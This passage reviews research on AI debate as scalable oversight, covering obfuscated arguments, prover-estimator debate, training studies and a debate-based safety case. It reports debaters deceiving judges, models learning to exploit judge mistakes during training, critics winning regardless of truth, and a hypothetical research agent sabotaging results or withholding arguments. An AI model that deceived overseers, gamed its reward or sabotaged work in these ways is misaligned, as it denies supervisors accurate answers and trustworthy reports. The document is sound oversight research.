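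Their early debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team responded by making debaters break their arguments into short claims and then debate a single disputed claim. It also let each debater question copies of the opponent that could not coordinate their answers.

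Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore still present a very large argument with a small error somewhere inside. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a large number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. An honest opponent can use a quick mathematical test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The opponent then knows that at least one of the 100 claims is false, but finding out which could take more computing power than either debater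 has. If only one range contains a factor, an opponent who challenges a range at random has a 1% chance of picking it.

The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every argument that is too large to check, because many correct arguments are just as large. More time would not help either, since the debaters themselves can't find the error. Experiments on short stories are unlikely to reveal the problem because a debater who has read the story can usually find a passage that counts against the wrong answer. Judges could score 95% on questions about these stories and still be wrong every time a debater uses an obfuscated argument.

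Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the opponent's role. In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, and doesn't need to locate the error.

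In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the dishonest prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't pick out the one where the estimate is furthest off. The prover also gains little from the high probabilities. If all 100 claims have to be true and the estimator treats them as independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is only about 37%.

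An honest prover with a sound argument of the same form would get the same estimate. The proof therefore relies on a stability assumption, that the conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Where the assumption fails, the protocol gives no answer. This is safer than a wrong answer, but it would make the protocol useless in any field where most good arguments are long series of steps that fail if any one step does.

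A protocol can also reward honesty in theory without models learning to be honest in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator, using questions from QuALITY. A stronger model checked the final claims. The two copies settled into uninformative strategies or exploited each other's weaknesses, and the training did not produce truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou argue that the small size of their models does not fully explain the failure, but their evidence for this is weak because they tested only one size.

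### What happens when debaters train

Training studies address the fourth claim directly, though nearly all of them use model judges. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model practised debating against itself about hidden stories, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The training used no answer key and rewarded the debaters according to the judge's confidence in their side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two main hidden-text studies, making it one of the closest substitutes for a human judge in this work.

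Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In one version, the judge assessed each solution alone. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The reward depended on the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

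With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

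Two other changes made matters worse. During training, the model learned faster to exploit a judge who picked the better of two solutions than one who saw a single solution, although comparing solutions should make each verdict easier, by the same reasoning that favours debate over consultancy. Accuracy also peaked lower and then fell faster when the model was asked for short numbered steps, which should make a solution easier to check. A developer who tested these formats only once, before training, could easily choose the wrong one.

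One-off tests can also undervalue part of a method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that rebuttals made no measurable difference when untrained models debated code and logic problems. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, a rebuttal helped keep its verdicts accurate during training.

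Debaters can learn to exploit a judge too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic came to win almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they believe that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers impose some such restriction. However, a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error. In a separate experiment, the model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

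Kenton and colleagues also describe another group's experiment, in which debate training made answers more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. This is possible because training can work as long as right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and nine answers in ten are right. The judge's accuracy is only 54.5%, yet a right answer still earns ten times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one. Judge accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of a training signal, even when researchers track it throughout training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says researchers should also measure how far a protocol amplifies a model's existing mistakes. It found that a judge was less likely to accept a model's own choice of answer when an opponent argued against that choice.

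Results from model judges can show that a mechanism is possible, for example that an opponent can stop a model from benefiting from a judge's mistakes. They can also reveal failures, over far more verdicts than people could give. They cannot show how large either effect would be with people. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, which people and AI systems do not share. Their judge also never changed, whereas people might learn to recognise a repeated trick, or stop paying attention. The effects could therefore be larger or smaller with people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but mostly failed to help weaker model judges.

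A judge's ability seems to matter as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of ability, as Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019.

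None of these training studies tested human judges on debates from successive stages of training. Such an experiment would need only a few hundred transcripts from each stage and would show whether people's two error rates change as the debaters improve.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

Even if training left a judge's skill unchanged, the same accuracy could mean very different levels of protection. Take a judge who accepts 88% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. With *p* as the share of answers that are right, *r* as the false rejection rate and *a* as the false acceptance rate,

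share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

The last column repeats the calculation for a judge who accepts 36% of wrong answers. The increase to 36% is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on story questions.

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | The same share if the judge accepts 36% of wrong answers |
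|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 836 | 6 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 440 | 60 | 12% | 29% |
| 90% | 88 | 108 | 55% | 79% |

The first judge is 88% accurate in every row. An experiment with an even mix of right and wrong answers would give the result in the middle row. In practice, a supervisor who asks a reliable system easy questions will accept few wrong answers, but one who asks about problems the system can rarely solve may accept more wrong answers than right ones. Developers are also likely to save human judges for questions automatic checks can't settle, where wrong answers may be more common.

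A supervisor who knew both error rates could work out the share of right answers from how often the judge accepts an answer. If the first judge accepted 19.6% of answers, about 10% of all answers would be right. But this calculation goes wrong if training has changed the error rates without anyone noticing. Suppose 90% of answers are wrong and the judge now accepts 36% of the wrong ones. The judge will accept 41.2% of all answers, and a supervisor who uses the old rates will conclude that 38% are right, when only 10% are.

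### What a safety case would require of human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to show that:

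- training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
- at that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases;
- continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a fixed limit;
- mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Human judges matter most for the second of these. Buhl and colleagues assume that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers" on the questions that reach a judge. The debaters would break each research problem down until they disagreed about one small claim, and a person would rule on that claim. Accuracy on complete mathematics solutions or questions about stories is only indirect evidence of how well people would judge such claims.

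The verdicts would also need to be free of large systematic errors. If three judges are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 96% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 88% of the time, and a debater can learn to win by steering towards claims the judges get wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases, and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

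They also limit it to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. The agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and is regularly reset by the company. This allows for imperfect judges, but the sketch does not specify how accurate they would have to be. That would depend on how many bad results the company could accept before one did serious harm.

To complete the argument, the developer would need not only better judges but also evidence that the debaters were not holding back winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, and that obfuscated arguments did not help debaters win. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case along these lines. Researchers could test the part about human judges by collecting the final disputed claims from debates between fully trained systems, choosing those that experts can settle, and measuring how often the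 judges side with the wrong debater.
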